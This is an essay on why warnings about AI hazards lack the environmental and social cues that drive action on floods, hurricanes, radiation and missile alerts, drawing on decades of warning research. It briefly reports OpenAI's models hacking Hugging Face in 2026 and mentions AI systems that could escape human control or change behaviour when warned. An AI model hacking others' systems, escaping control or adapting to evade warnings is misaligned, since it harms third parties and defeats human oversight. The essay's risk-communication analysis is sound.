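# Why AI hazards lack the cues that make people act on disaster warnings

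## How people decide to act on a disaster warning

Since the 1950s, researchers have asked people who lived through floods, hurricanes, tornadoes, volcanic eruptions, chemical spills and nuclear accidents what they did when the warning came. This work, usually called warning research, gives a fairly detailed picture of what happens between hearing about a danger and acting on it. Governments and companies have now started issuing warnings about artificial intelligence, and it is much less clear that the findings apply to them.

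A person who hears a tornado siren can look outside and see a dark sky and neighbours heading for the basement, and in the last minutes can hear a roar. Readers of the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) had no such signs around them to confirm what they had read. The two leading AI developers announced on Saturday, 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. The companies supported a faster move to newer encryption standards, said the public faced no immediate threat, and did not name the affected algorithms.

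### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people get from signs of danger to a protective action. A protective action is anything a person or agency does to reduce harm, such as evacuating a house or disconnecting a computer system. The model (PADM) draws on decades of studies of real events.

The decision to act starts with three inputs. Environmental cues are sights, sounds or smells that signal the onset of a threat. Social cues come from what other people do, such as neighbours packing their cars. Warnings are messages that someone sends on purpose. Hazards differ widely in the environmental cues they provide. A funnel cloud is unmistakable, the sea drawing back before a tsunami is easy to misread, and radiation gives no cue.

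A warning can influence people only if they receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings, but the town's residents routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Other warnings reach people but use terms they don't understand, such as "millirem".

What people understand then shapes three core perceptions. The first is of the threat, including how likely it is and what it would do to them and their families, from death and injury to lost days of work. The second is of the available protective actions, including whether they would work (a belief psychologists call response efficacy) and how much money, time, effort and skill they would take. The third is of the other parties involved, such as officials, scientists, the news media and employers. People judge whether these parties are knowledgeable and honest,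 and who is responsible for protection. In early research on earthquakes, people who had done little to prepare tended to think that coping with earthquakes was mainly the federal government's responsibility.

Lindell and Perry consider it a major finding that perceived risk, though usually important, sometimes matters less than the other perceptions. Someone can be very frightened and still do nothing because they think the recommended action is useless or someone else's responsibility.

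People deciding how to respond to a warning ask in turn whether the threat is real, whether they need to do anything, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to do it now. They often delay at the last question, because protecting themselves takes resources they would rather use for something else. Many hurricane evacuees put off leaving until the last minute, forgetting that bad weather and heavy traffic will slow them down.

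People who have firmly decided to leave sometimes can't, because they have no car, no safe route or no place to go. Families rarely set off until they have found each other or agreed on a place to meet.

Lindell and Perry acknowledge that not everyone goes through these steps in order, since a sufficiently credible or powerful source can get immediate compliance without explaining anything. They also acknowledge that some parts of the model have extensive support, some have conflicting findings and some are largely untested. Where the model implies that one perception should fully explain the effect of another, the few direct tests have found only a partial explanation. The PADM is probably more useful for identifying where a warning can fail than for predicting who will act.

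### Why people check before they act

When people can't answer one of those questions with a plain yes or no, they look for more information. The more questions a warning leaves open, the more they have to search. Each new report can raise another doubt, and Lindell and Perry note that this cycle can continue until it is too late to finish a protective action before the hazard arrives.

Researchers call this checking and talking "milling". The disaster-risk site PreventionWeb traces the term to the sociologists Turner and Killian, who used it for a group's loosely organised efforts to work out what to do. Dennis Mileti later applied it to the way people seek and share information after a warning. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public alerts, reports that milling happens whatever the hazard, whoever issues the warning and whatever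 technology delivers it.

Milling, the search for more information before acting, is easy to mistake for foolishness. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, call panic a myth except in very unusual conditions, such as a closed room with an obvious source of death and too little time for everyone to escape. Officials often fear panic anyway, and Mileti and Peek think the myth does real damage because officials who believe it withhold the information that people are searching for.

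The response to the tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May 2011 shows how people mill even when they have only minutes to act. The tornado killed 159 people directly. The first sirens sounded at 5:11 pm, the tornado touched down southwest of the city at about 5:34, and the sirens sounded again at 5:38 as it began to do severe damage in western Joplin. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011) analysed the accounts of 54 residents. Most had not gone to shelter at the first warning, and had taken in two to nine signals before they acted.

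One Joplin survivor heard the siren while driving to a restaurant. The restaurant wouldn't let him in, which convinced him that the threat was real. He drove to another one nearby, where the staff seated him and took his order, and his worry faded. Another man heard the siren, turned to the television, understood that the tornado was about seven miles to the north, and sat on his porch with a cigar. He and his family reached the top of the basement stairs as the tornado destroyed their home. These accounts come from a small, local sample, which the assessment team presented as a case study. But *Field Research to Application* (Kuligowski, 2020), which also drew on interviews with Joplin survivors, similarly found that most people responsible for their own or others' safety took protective action only when they could see or hear the danger.

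Longer warnings may reduce the checking people do before they act. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) compared shorter and longer mobile phone messages and found that the longer ones left people less inclined to search for confirmation. The study measured intentions rather than behavior in an actual emergency. The National Academies also cite research in which people under stress read only a few words of such messages, and a longer message can't help people who don't read the rest of it.

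The encryption warnings of December 2026 also prompted a good deal of checking. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. The same day, in a joint statement with two other government offices, the agency said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, since the first concerned classified and military networks and the second the danger in general, but they were hard to interpret together. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, noted that the agency did not specify the vulnerable systems or the nature of the discoveries.

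So people looked for more information. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should switch quickly anyway. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared as investors tried to make sense of what was happening, and the falling price may have been the closest equivalent to the cue people get from seeing a neighbour pack a car before a disaster.

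Many people in Joplin who kept checking eventually saw signs of the danger in the sky, but those who checked on the encryption warnings could find only more statements, including a US official's assurance that "Bank accounts are not being drained."

### What belongs in a warning

Much of the practical advice in warning research is about answering people's questions before they have to ask. Mileti and Peek list five things that every warning should contain:

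- Hazard: what is about to happen and how it could hurt people.
- Location: who is at risk and who is not, in terms that locals recognise.
- Time: how long people have, and when they should be finished.
- Guidance: exactly what to do, because to some people "evacuate" may mean going as far as the front yard.
- Source: who is issuing the warning, preferably a mix of scientists, officials and reputable organisations.

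A warning should also be written in a style that is specific, with street names and clock times where the sender has them, and consistent, with any change from the last message explained. It should sound certain and be clear to someone with no technical background. It should also be accurate, since people who suspect they aren't getting the whole truth may stop believing the source. Mileti and Peek also recommend including enough detail to act on and sending the warning through several channels.

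Under the rule about certainty, officials can admit doubt about the hazard as long as they are definite about their advice. In one example, they say plainly that they cannot know whether a reactor will explode, and that they have decided to evacuate everyone within two miles anyway.

### Does the same psychology apply to AI?

Mileti and Peek claim that people respond to warnings according to the same principles whatever the hazard, from floods, earthquakes and tornadoes to explosions and toxic chemicals. If they are right, and if the claim also holds for AI, anyone writing an AI warning can use half a century of research on other hazards.

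The claim is about the process of deciding, so people may ask the same questions about every hazard and reach very different answers. Mileti and Peek themselves observe that a flood warning is harder to believe on a sunny day, or when the neighbours are staying put. The National Academies report that people respond faster to dreaded hazards such as chemical and nuclear accidents. A weak response to an AI warning is therefore consistent with the claim. A counterexample would be a hazard for which the principles themselves failed, such as one where specific and consistent messages made no difference.

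An AI hazard is a way AI could cause large-scale harm, such as by running a cyberattack, helping with a biological weapon, or acting outside human control. A smaller event of this type has already happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

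Warnings about such hazards come in two kinds. A long-run warning is meant to get people to prepare for a danger that may arise over months or years. Axios covered a typical one in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled cyberattacks. An emergency alert is meant to get people to act within minutes, hours or days on harm that is imminent or under way. An example would be a message telling hospitals to disconnect a system tonight because an AI-run attack is spreading through it. The December encryption statements were long-run warnings, since they called for a migration that takes months even for Anthropic and OpenAI. But the word "immediately" made them sound like emergency alerts, which is unlikely to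 have helped.

AI hazards differ from the ones on Mileti and Peek's list in four main ways:

- They give few visible signs, and almost nobody has lived through one.
- Qualified people disagree about how likely the danger is and how bad it would be.
- The companies that create the risk also issue many of the warnings, and they have money at stake; Axios, in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), described OpenAI and Anthropic trying to impress Wall Street and reassure governments at the same time.
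- A capable AI system could observe a warning and change its behaviour in response, which no flood can do.

Another mismatch is that most of the evidence concerns households choosing what to do within hours or days. Lindell and Perry say that in an emergency people may pass through every stage of their model in minutes. They believe the model also covers slower choices, such as buying insurance or bolting a house to its foundation, but say that its overlap with models of gradual behaviour change needs more study. They report that when a warning gives no deadline, such as a prediction of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years, people tend to monitor the situation passively until the threat is imminent or the disaster has struck.

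Mileti and Peek describe officials mainly as the people who assess a threat and send the warning, but long-run warnings about AI are often addressed to officials. A minister or regulator who receives one has years to think, a budget to defend and other agencies to consult, so a study of families leaving before a hurricane is only indirect evidence of what that person will do. It is better evidence of what a hospital administrator will do with an hour to decide whether to take the network offline, though the administrator is also deciding for an institution rather than a family.

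## Hazards that give no visible sign

AI hazards give people very little to see or hear. How much this matters depends on how strongly sights and sounds prompt people to act on other hazards. The best evidence comes from hurricanes, because researchers have surveyed coastal residents after dozens of storms about what they noticed, what officials told them and whether they left.

### What cues do in a hurricane

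Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, pooled 38 studies of real hurricanes and 11 that asked people what they would do in an imagined one. They found that official warnings, seeing storm conditions and seeing what other people did all had consistent effects on evacuation. The numbers below come from an earlier version of the analysis, Huang's doctoral dissertation *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2014), which covered 35 studies of real hurricanes. Each number is the average correlation between one factor and the decision to leave, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

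| Factor | Studies of real hurricanes | People | Average correlation (95% interval) | Average in imagined hurricanes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving an official warning | 16 | 16,706 | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.42) | 0.15 |
| Seeing peers evacuate | 8 | 3,729 | 0.32 (0.24 to 0.40) | no estimate |
| Expecting deaths or injuries | 6 | 1,838 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.32) | no estimate |
| Seeing businesses close | 2 | 1,069 | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | no estimate |
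| Seeing storm conditions | 2 | 1,069 | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) | 0.17 |
| Intensity of the storm | 8 | 13,372 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.31 |

In a town where half the residents see their peers evacuating and half the residents leave, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that about 66% of those who saw others leave also left, compared with 34% of those who didn't. Seeing others leave correlates with evacuation almost as strongly as an official warning does. The correlation for seeing the storm itself appears about half as strong, but only two studies measured it, and Huang treated six studies as the minimum for a meaningful conclusion.

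Some of this correlation is surely not causal. Neighbours on a low-lying street face the same risk and hear the same evacuation order, so they would tend to leave together even if they didn't see each other go. Still, all eight studies of peers evacuating found a significant positive relationship, and such agreement is unusual in this literature. People who said they relied on peers for storm information were only slightly more likely to leave (0.11), so seeing what peers did seems to have mattered more than getting information from them.

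The last column of the table is a reason for caution about the evidence on AI. When people imagined a hurricane, its intensity had a fairly large effect on what they said they would do, and an official warning had a modest one. In real hurricanes, the reverse was true. Only two studies of imagined storms measured intensity, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain. Almost nobody has lived through an AI emergency, so people answering surveys about one have to imagine it. If the hurricane pattern holds for AI, those surveys will overstate the effect of an event's severity on what people do and understate the effect of an official warning.

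### Why a later analysis came out differently

*Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a meta-analysis of 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018, lists four factors associated with evacuation in its abstract: living in a mobile home, perceiving a high risk, being female and being Hispanic. The list does not include official warnings or cues.

Official warnings may still have an effect even though they are not on that list. Their correlations in Huang's collection ranged from -0.04 to 0.64, perhaps because researchers count everything from a forecaster's hurricane watch to a mandatory evacuation order as a "warning". When studies differ this much, the random-effects method used in the later analysis gives a wide interval for the average, so the typical effect remains uncertain.

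The absence of social cues is harder to explain, because the studies of peers evacuating agree so well. A meta-analysis can miss such cues if it pools adjusted estimates, which come from statistical models that hold other factors constant. Suppose that seeing the neighbours pack makes people afraid, and that fear makes them leave. A simple comparison captures the whole effect. A model that also includes fear compares people who are equally afraid, and among them, seeing the neighbours pack may make no difference. If the correlation between seeing the neighbours pack and fear is 0.5, the correlation between fear and leaving is also 0.5, and there is no other connection, then the simple correlation between seeing the neighbours pack and leaving is 0.25. The adjusted effect is zero, even though the neighbours' influence is the same in both calculations.

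Huang's own surveys suggest that cues work this way. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, Huang analysed mail surveys from two Louisiana parishes and seven Texas counties. What people saw around them affected how threatening they expected the storm to be and how fast they expected it to arrive. Those expectations affected how much wind damage, injury and disruption they expected, which affected whether they left. Official warnings also affected whether people left, independently of what they expected the storm to do to them. Huang explains this direct effect by suggesting that some people follow a trusted source without working through the details of the threat.

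If adjustment hides the effects of cues, studies that report adjusted estimates should find smaller effects than studies that report simple correlations, but Huang judged the two types of study to be generally consistent. For peers evacuating, the simple correlations average 0.35, and the figures imply about 0.28 for the remaining studies, so most of the effect remains. For official warnings, the simple correlations average 0.25 and the remaining studies about 0.43, which is the opposite of the expected difference, though part of that may come from converting one type of statistic into another. If the later analysis relied heavily on adjusted estimates, that could partly explain why social cues are missing from its list. Its different choice of studies could also contribute.

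Social cues probably matter in hurricanes, mostly by making the danger feel real. The direct effect of official warnings is more useful for understanding hazards without cues, because it suggests that a warning can lead some people to act even when they see no sign of danger. This evidence is only suggestive, because everyone in these studies was facing a hurricane, and the weather gave them another reason to believe the warning.

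### Three Mile Island

Radiation and some toxic chemicals give people no environmental cue. The best-studied case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave.

*Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980), a memo from the research director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the number of people who left at about 144,000, or 39% of everyone living within 15 miles. Mileti and Peek say that more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. Researchers call it shadow evacuation when people leave without being advised to.

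The estimate comes from a telephone survey of about 1,500 households by the firm Mountain West Research in July and August 1979. The firm called 450 households within five miles of the plant, 350 between five and ten miles away and 200 between ten and 15 miles away, plus small groups up to 55 miles out. The results are reliable within 15 miles of the plant but only rough beyond that. Respondents were recalling events from several months earlier, but few are likely to have forgotten whether they evacuated. Other surveys produced somewhat higher estimates.

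Those who left travelled 100 miles on average, stayed away for five days and mostly went to friends or relatives. The average evacuating household spent $198. Budnitz put the net economic loss within 15 miles at $9 million, counting lost pay, lost business income and evacuation costs. Nobody formally declared an emergency, which left local safety officials unsure who was responsible for what.

Mileti and Peek attribute the large number of evacuees to inconsistent messages, and report that 83% of evacuees cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason for leaving. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. People are not very good at knowing why they did something, and as Huang points out about hurricane surveys, reasons collected only from those who left have no comparison group. The 61% who stayed lived in the same area and had access to the same news. If most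 of them also found it confusing, then confusion doesn't explain why some people left and others stayed.

Alarming news coverage is the other obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Power Magazine describes an analysis of the first week's network, wire service and major newspaper coverage by the Kemeny Commission, the US government's inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident. The commission had expected sensationalism. Of the passages that were clearly alarming or clearly reassuring, 60% were reassuring. The share rose to 73% for passages on technical matters, which left out complaints about poor information and the fears of local residents.

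People can be left not knowing what to believe even when most coverage is reassuring. If three experts call a river safe and a fourth calls it dangerous, a person can go and look at the water. Residents around Three Mile Island couldn't check for radiation that way, so they had to decide whom to trust. Leaving for a few days was a fairly easy way to stay safe even if they trusted the wrong people.

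A better message might have kept some of them at home. Mileti and Peek think it is inconsistent to tell people that radioactive material may escape but that they should not worry. It would be consistent to tell them it may escape and ask them to keep monitoring the situation. They also recommend telling people outside the danger zone that they are safe and why, because some will otherwise leave and may block the roads for people who need to evacuate. Huang raises the same concern about Houston, which lies on the evacuation route from the coast at Galveston. If too many inland residents leave, people from the coast may still be in traffic when the hurricane arrives.

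Mileti and Peek also advise describing a hazard physically, which seems especially important when it is invisible. A warning that radioactive material might escape leaves the danger in what they call a "black box". They would explain instead that rising pressure could cause an explosion, which would release material into the air like a cloud that thins out as it travels downwind. Someone who can picture the cloud understands why they should close the car windows. People can picture much of a flood without help, but most can't picture radiation or an AI-run cyberattack until someone describes it to them.

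### The missile alert in Hawaii

People do not always run from a threat they cannot see. In January 2018, people across Hawaii received an emergency alert on their phones that a ballistic missile was on its way, that they should "seek immediate shelter", and that this was not a drill. The alert was a mistake, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it.

DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *'Death was not in the agenda for the day'*, surveyed residents about what they had done. Most respondents did not seek shelter straight away, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the research. They first looked for more information from major news outlets and social media, and checked what other people were doing. Researchers have seen this behaviour, called milling, in many other disasters, but here residents had no visible sign of the threat to check. DeYoung told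 the university that people "wanted multiple cues to validate the warning".

Some people who checked the missile alert found a correction before the official one arrived. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, tweeted that the alert was an error, and 16% of respondents said they had seen and shared the tweet. Checking helped these people only because the alert was false. In a real attack, people would probably have seen nothing until the missile arrived, so they couldn't tell from an empty sky whether the alert was real.

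The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so the survey can't establish what share of Hawaii's population checked before sheltering. It probably overstates how many people went online, since heavy social media users were more likely to see the invitation. People with dramatic stories may also have been more willing to respond. The survey is better evidence that checking was common, and of how people checked, than of the exact percentage who did.

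Respondents also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. This could be because the false alert was about a missile, or because tsunamis are familiar in Hawaii and sometimes come with natural warning signs.

### Why people fled in one case and checked in the other

The two cases are more alike than they look, because the Pennsylvania survey counted everyone who left at any time during the emergency, while the Hawaii survey asked what people did in the minutes after an alert. Many of the Pennsylvania evacuees may well have spent a day or two phoning relatives and watching the news before they packed. If the Hawaii alert had lasted a week, many people might have left the islands. On this view, people went through the same process in both places, but in Hawaii the correction cut it short.

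But time can't be the whole explanation, since people in Hawaii had been told they had almost none and still spent it checking whether the threat was real. People's options for protecting themselves probably mattered too. Families near Three Mile Island could drive to a relative's house, and being 100 miles from a leaking reactor was obviously safer than being next to it. In the Protective Action Decision Model's terms, leaving had high response efficacy. Hawaii's residents were on islands, facing what many would have assumed was a nuclear weapon, with a message that did not explain what counted as shelter or how long they had. DeYoung and colleagues found fatalism in some of the accounts, and people who doubt that hiding would help have reason to keep checking whether a threat is real.

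The third likely influence is how people already felt about the hazard. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarised research in which members of the public rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether people could control their own exposure. Ratings on different characteristics tended to be correlated, and two dimensions accounted for most of the variation.

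Hazards high in "dread" seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in who bears the risk. Hazards high in "unknown risk" are unobservable, new, poorly understood by science, and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored very high on both. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths much more closely.

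Slovic also argued that people treat an accident with a dreaded and poorly understood technology as a signal that worse may be coming. His main example was Three Mile Island, which killed no one at the time but had enormous social and economic consequences. If he is right, the confusing news that week was only part of the reason many people evacuated. They had also dreaded radiation for years, and the accident suggested to them that the people in charge did not fully understand the reactor.

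Dread may explain why people take an invisible threat seriously enough to act, but it can't explain the difference from Hawaii, since people must dread a nuclear missile about as much as anything. Whether they run, hide or keep reading the news depends on how much time they have and whether any of those options looks useful.

### Where AI falls on dread and unknown risk

AI hazards fit the description of an unknown risk almost perfectly, because they are new, people can't observe them, and specialists don't fully understand the systems involved. How much people dread them is less clear, because "AI" covers so many things. A system acting outside human control has nearly every dread characteristic on Slovic's list, including catastrophic potential and the feeling that nobody is in charge. But people also choose to use chatbots every day for recipes and homework, and voluntary, familiar activities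 tend to score low on dread. An AI-run cyberattack may remind people of ordinary computer trouble, which rarely frightens them.

The wording of an emergency alert could therefore make a big difference. If officials announce a "network disruption", many people will probably treat it as a fault and wait for someone to fix it. If officials announce that an AI system is out of control, the reaction may be closer to the one at Three Mile Island, with people withdrawing their savings or leaving cities that are in no danger. This is a guess based on how people responded to other hazards. Mild wording may not prevent panic either, since 144,000 people left the area in Pennsylvania despite plentiful reassurance.

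### What an AI emergency would look like

Some AI emergencies would have visible effects, such as failed card payments, hospital system outages or power cuts. These are environmental cues, but poor ones, because ordinary faults also cause them.

A sign is useful for identifying a hazard only if it rarely appears without that hazard. A funnel cloud rarely appears without a tornado, but payment terminals often freeze for ordinary reasons. Suppose a hospital's network goes down ten times for ordinary reasons for every time an AI-run attack takes it down. The chance that any given failure is an attack is then one in 11, or about 9%, even if every attack causes a failure. Staff will be right to assume an ordinary fault nearly every time, and that habit will be hard to break when the cause is an attack.

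Even a big cyberattack may not be recognisable by its scale, because an accident can cause similar disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. To a traveller looking at a blank departure board, it looked just like a major cyberattack, and the company had to tell the public that it wasn't one.

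Social cues would be weak too. Evacuation is public, and anyone living near Three Mile Island could see cars leaving. When a company disconnects its servers to protect them, other people either see nothing or see that its website has stopped working and take this for another symptom of the fault.

Mistaking a faulty update for an attack, or the reverse, is harmful. If an update is at fault, a hospital is usually best off keeping its other systems running and waiting for a repair. If an attack is spreading between systems, waiting could be the worst choice, and the hospital may need to cut its connections within minutes. But disconnecting every time a screen freezes will itself harm patients.

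Specialists have more evidence than the public, but even they find AI harder to identify than radiation. A radiation meter detects what people's senses can't, and gives officials a reading to interpret. No equivalent meter exists for AI involvement in a cyberattack. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from records of logins and commands, which may look much the same whether the intruder was a person, a person using an AI tool, or an AI system acting without instructions. The right response depends heavily on which it was, because arresting a criminal gang won't stop an AI system that is acting by itself, and shutting down a model does little if a gang can switch to another one.

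The developer of a system is often best placed to identify it, because the developer can check its own records of what the model did. But this doesn't guarantee a quick answer. OpenAI was running the models that hacked Hugging Face, and by its own account it still reacted more slowly than it could have.

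## Acting without past experience of the hazard

Almost nobody has lived through an AI emergency. Evidence from other hazards that such inexperience makes people slower to act on a warning is weak, even though someone whose house has flooded would seem to need less persuading about the next flood. Two-thirds of the hurricane studies that Huang and colleagues pooled found no significant relationship between past experience and evacuation.

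### Why the kind of experience matters

One reason may be that researchers often ask about experience too vaguely. Someone who lost a roof and someone who followed Hurricane Katrina on the news could both answer yes to "Have you experienced a hurricane?" In *The Effects of Past Hurricane Experiences on Evacuation Intentions through Risk Perception*, Demuth, Morss and colleagues (2016) asked about several experiences separately. They surveyed 255 people living near the coast in Miami-Dade County, Florida, and showed them a forecast for an imaginary Category 4 hurricane that might affect Miami within 48 hours. They then asked how likely people were to evacuate, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average answer was 7.0. For each experience, the table compares people whose household had it with people whose household had not, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education.

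| Past experience of a hurricane | Share who had it | Difference in intention to evacuate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evacuating | 46% | +1.59 (0.93 to 2.26) |
| Property damage | 56% | −0.01 (−0.75 to 0.73) |
| Other financial loss | 27% | −0.25 (−1.05 to 0.56) |
| Emotional distress | 44% | 0.00 (−0.72 to 0.72) |

Only having evacuated before made a clear difference, and it was a fairly big one.

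Some of the averages near zero combine opposing effects. Demuth and colleagues also asked how likely and harmful people expected the hurricane to be, how afraid it made them, whether they felt able to leave, and whether leaving would keep them safe (response efficacy). They then multiplied the effect of each experience on a belief or feeling by the effect of that belief or feeling on the intention to evacuate. People who had found an earlier hurricane distressing scored 1.49 points higher on fear, and each point of fear added 0.07 to their intention to leave, which comes to about +0.10. But they also scored 0.73 points lower on feeling able to leave, and each point on that measure added 0.13, which comes to about −0.10, so the two effects cancelled out. People who had suffered property damage were less inclined to think that leaving would keep them safe, perhaps because they hoped to protect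 their homes by staying. People who had evacuated before scored higher on all four measures.

This is a single survey about a hypothetical hurricane, and only 260 people completed it out of 17,050 addresses invited. The effects that operate through beliefs are small, and some are statistically uncertain. Demuth and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of past evacuation may also partly reflect temperament, because cautious people left for the last hurricane and will leave for the next one. About 60% of that effect did not operate through anything they measured.

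Still, having evacuated before would plausibly help, because a person who has done it knows which road to take, what to pack and who will put them up. If that is why it helps, people can get useful experience without a disaster. Staff at a hospital that has spent a day working on paper with its network disconnected know how to do it and roughly how much it disrupts their work, even if no AI-run attack has ever hit the hospital. The lack of practice may then matter more than the lack of past AI disasters.

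Past damage may do more to encourage slower kinds of protection. Florida International University (FIU, 2025) found in a poll that Floridians whose homes had been damaged by hurricanes were more likely to feel vulnerable and to prepare. This is compatible with the Miami survey, because someone who has lost a roof may buy storm shutters but still stay at home during the next hurricane. Similarly, a company that has suffered a cyberattack may spend more on security but still hesitate to disconnect anything when an alert arrives.

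### Near misses

Many people's main experience of a hazard is escaping it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes, and so feel safer than before.

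Dillon and Tinsley later tested this with Matthew Cronin on members of the public and professional risk experts, according to Newswise. Participants who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less flood insurance than the others, or none. A lucky escape also made people less willing to evacuate from a possible hurricane. The experts made the same mistake as the public.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but seeing it as one that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. For example, a homeowner whose house survives a storm may feel reassured, but probably less so if a tree has landed where the car is usually parked. Tinsley and colleagues found the same pattern for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises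 in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

It is less certain how near misses change people's thinking. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that harmless near misses made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk. This optimism helped explain why they took less protective action. In *Close encounters*, an article for PreventionWeb, Dillon attributes the effect to a weaker sense of how bad the event would be, rather than a lower estimate of its probability. If that's right, repeating the probability to people who have had a lucky escape won't help much, and it would be better to describe what nearly happened to them.

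Feeling safer after an escape can be reasonable if a safeguard worked, such as a flood wall that held, but not if the hurricane happened to turn, because that tells people nothing about where the next one will go. Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as escapes by chance, so the extra confidence in their experiments is never justified. Outside an experiment, people often have to work out whether luck or a safeguard saved them.

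Hurricane Dorian let researchers look for the effect in real life. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida over five days in 2019, while forecasters still thought the storm might make landfall there. The storm missed Florida, and several months later 255 of the residents answered the questions again. Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, while their concern about the consequences and their estimates of probability and damage had not changed significantly. This fits the experiments only loosely. People are bound to worry more while a Category 5 hurricane is approaching, and nobody had surveyed these residents before the storm formed, so the drop may just be a return to normal. The residents also became less averse to risk in general,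 which Dillon and Tinsley did not find in their experiments.

Near misses can also leave people shaken. University at Buffalo's *Survivors' near-miss experiences on 9/11 linked to post-traumatic stress* (2019) describes a study of 1,433 people, some of whom said that they or someone close to them had narrowly escaped the attacks of 11 September 2001. These people reported sudden, traumatic memories more often, and the memories persisted over three years. Distress may partly explain why they reported near misses, since distressed people could be more likely to count a remote connection, such as having turned down a job in the World Trade Center a couple of months earlier. But these people also knew exactly what they had escaped, because thousands of others had died in the attacks. People spared by a hurricane that turns out to sea don't see comparable losses.

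### Learning from harmless use

More than a billion people use AI, and nearly all of their experience with it has been harmless. This probably makes warnings about AI harder to believe.

Psychologists distinguish between learning about a risk from experience and learning about it from a description, such as a percentage in a leaflet. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) reports experiments in which people chose between two decks of cards and then drew one card for real money. Every card in the first deck paid $9. In the second deck, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so both decks paid $9 a draw on average. Only 24% of people who learned about the decks by turning over as many cards as they liked chose the sure $9, compared with 72% of another group who saw the same odds in a pie chart.

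Part of the explanation is that people can miss a rare event by chance. Someone who turns over seven cards from the second deck, putting each one back, has a 48% probability of never seeing a zero (0.9⁷). Weber's other explanation is that people give recent events more weight than distant ones, and a rare event probably hasn't happened recently.

People who learned from the cards discounted the rare outcome even when it was a good one. When the choice was between a sure $1 and a 10% chance of $10, 68% of them took the sure dollar, compared with 40% of those who saw the odds, so boldness alone doesn't explain their choices. Rarity can't fully explain the gap between the groups either, because a big gap also appeared when the choice was between $1 and an even chance of $2. The gap is well established. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning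 and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe more than a decade of research in which people systematically chose differently depending on how they had learned the odds.

The arithmetic is similar for any product that rarely does harm. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing harm each time someone uses it, and each person uses it 20 times. About 82% of people (0.99^20) will see no harm. The other 18% will see harm at least once in 20 uses, a rate of 5% or more. Judging by their own experience, most people will think the system is perfectly safe, and the rest will think it is at least five times as dangerous as it is. Weber describes the same pattern for rare events generally. People worry about them too little on average, and too much when one has just happened.

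Twenty harmless uses are also weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the chance of harm were 14% per use, about one person in 20 would get through all of them without a problem. The combined experience of a billion people is much better evidence, but mainly about ordinary use of existing systems. It is hardly any evidence about whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, because that depends on what a few malicious people manage to do with it. It is also hardly any evidence about whether a future system could escape human control, which depends partly on abilities that current chatbots lack.

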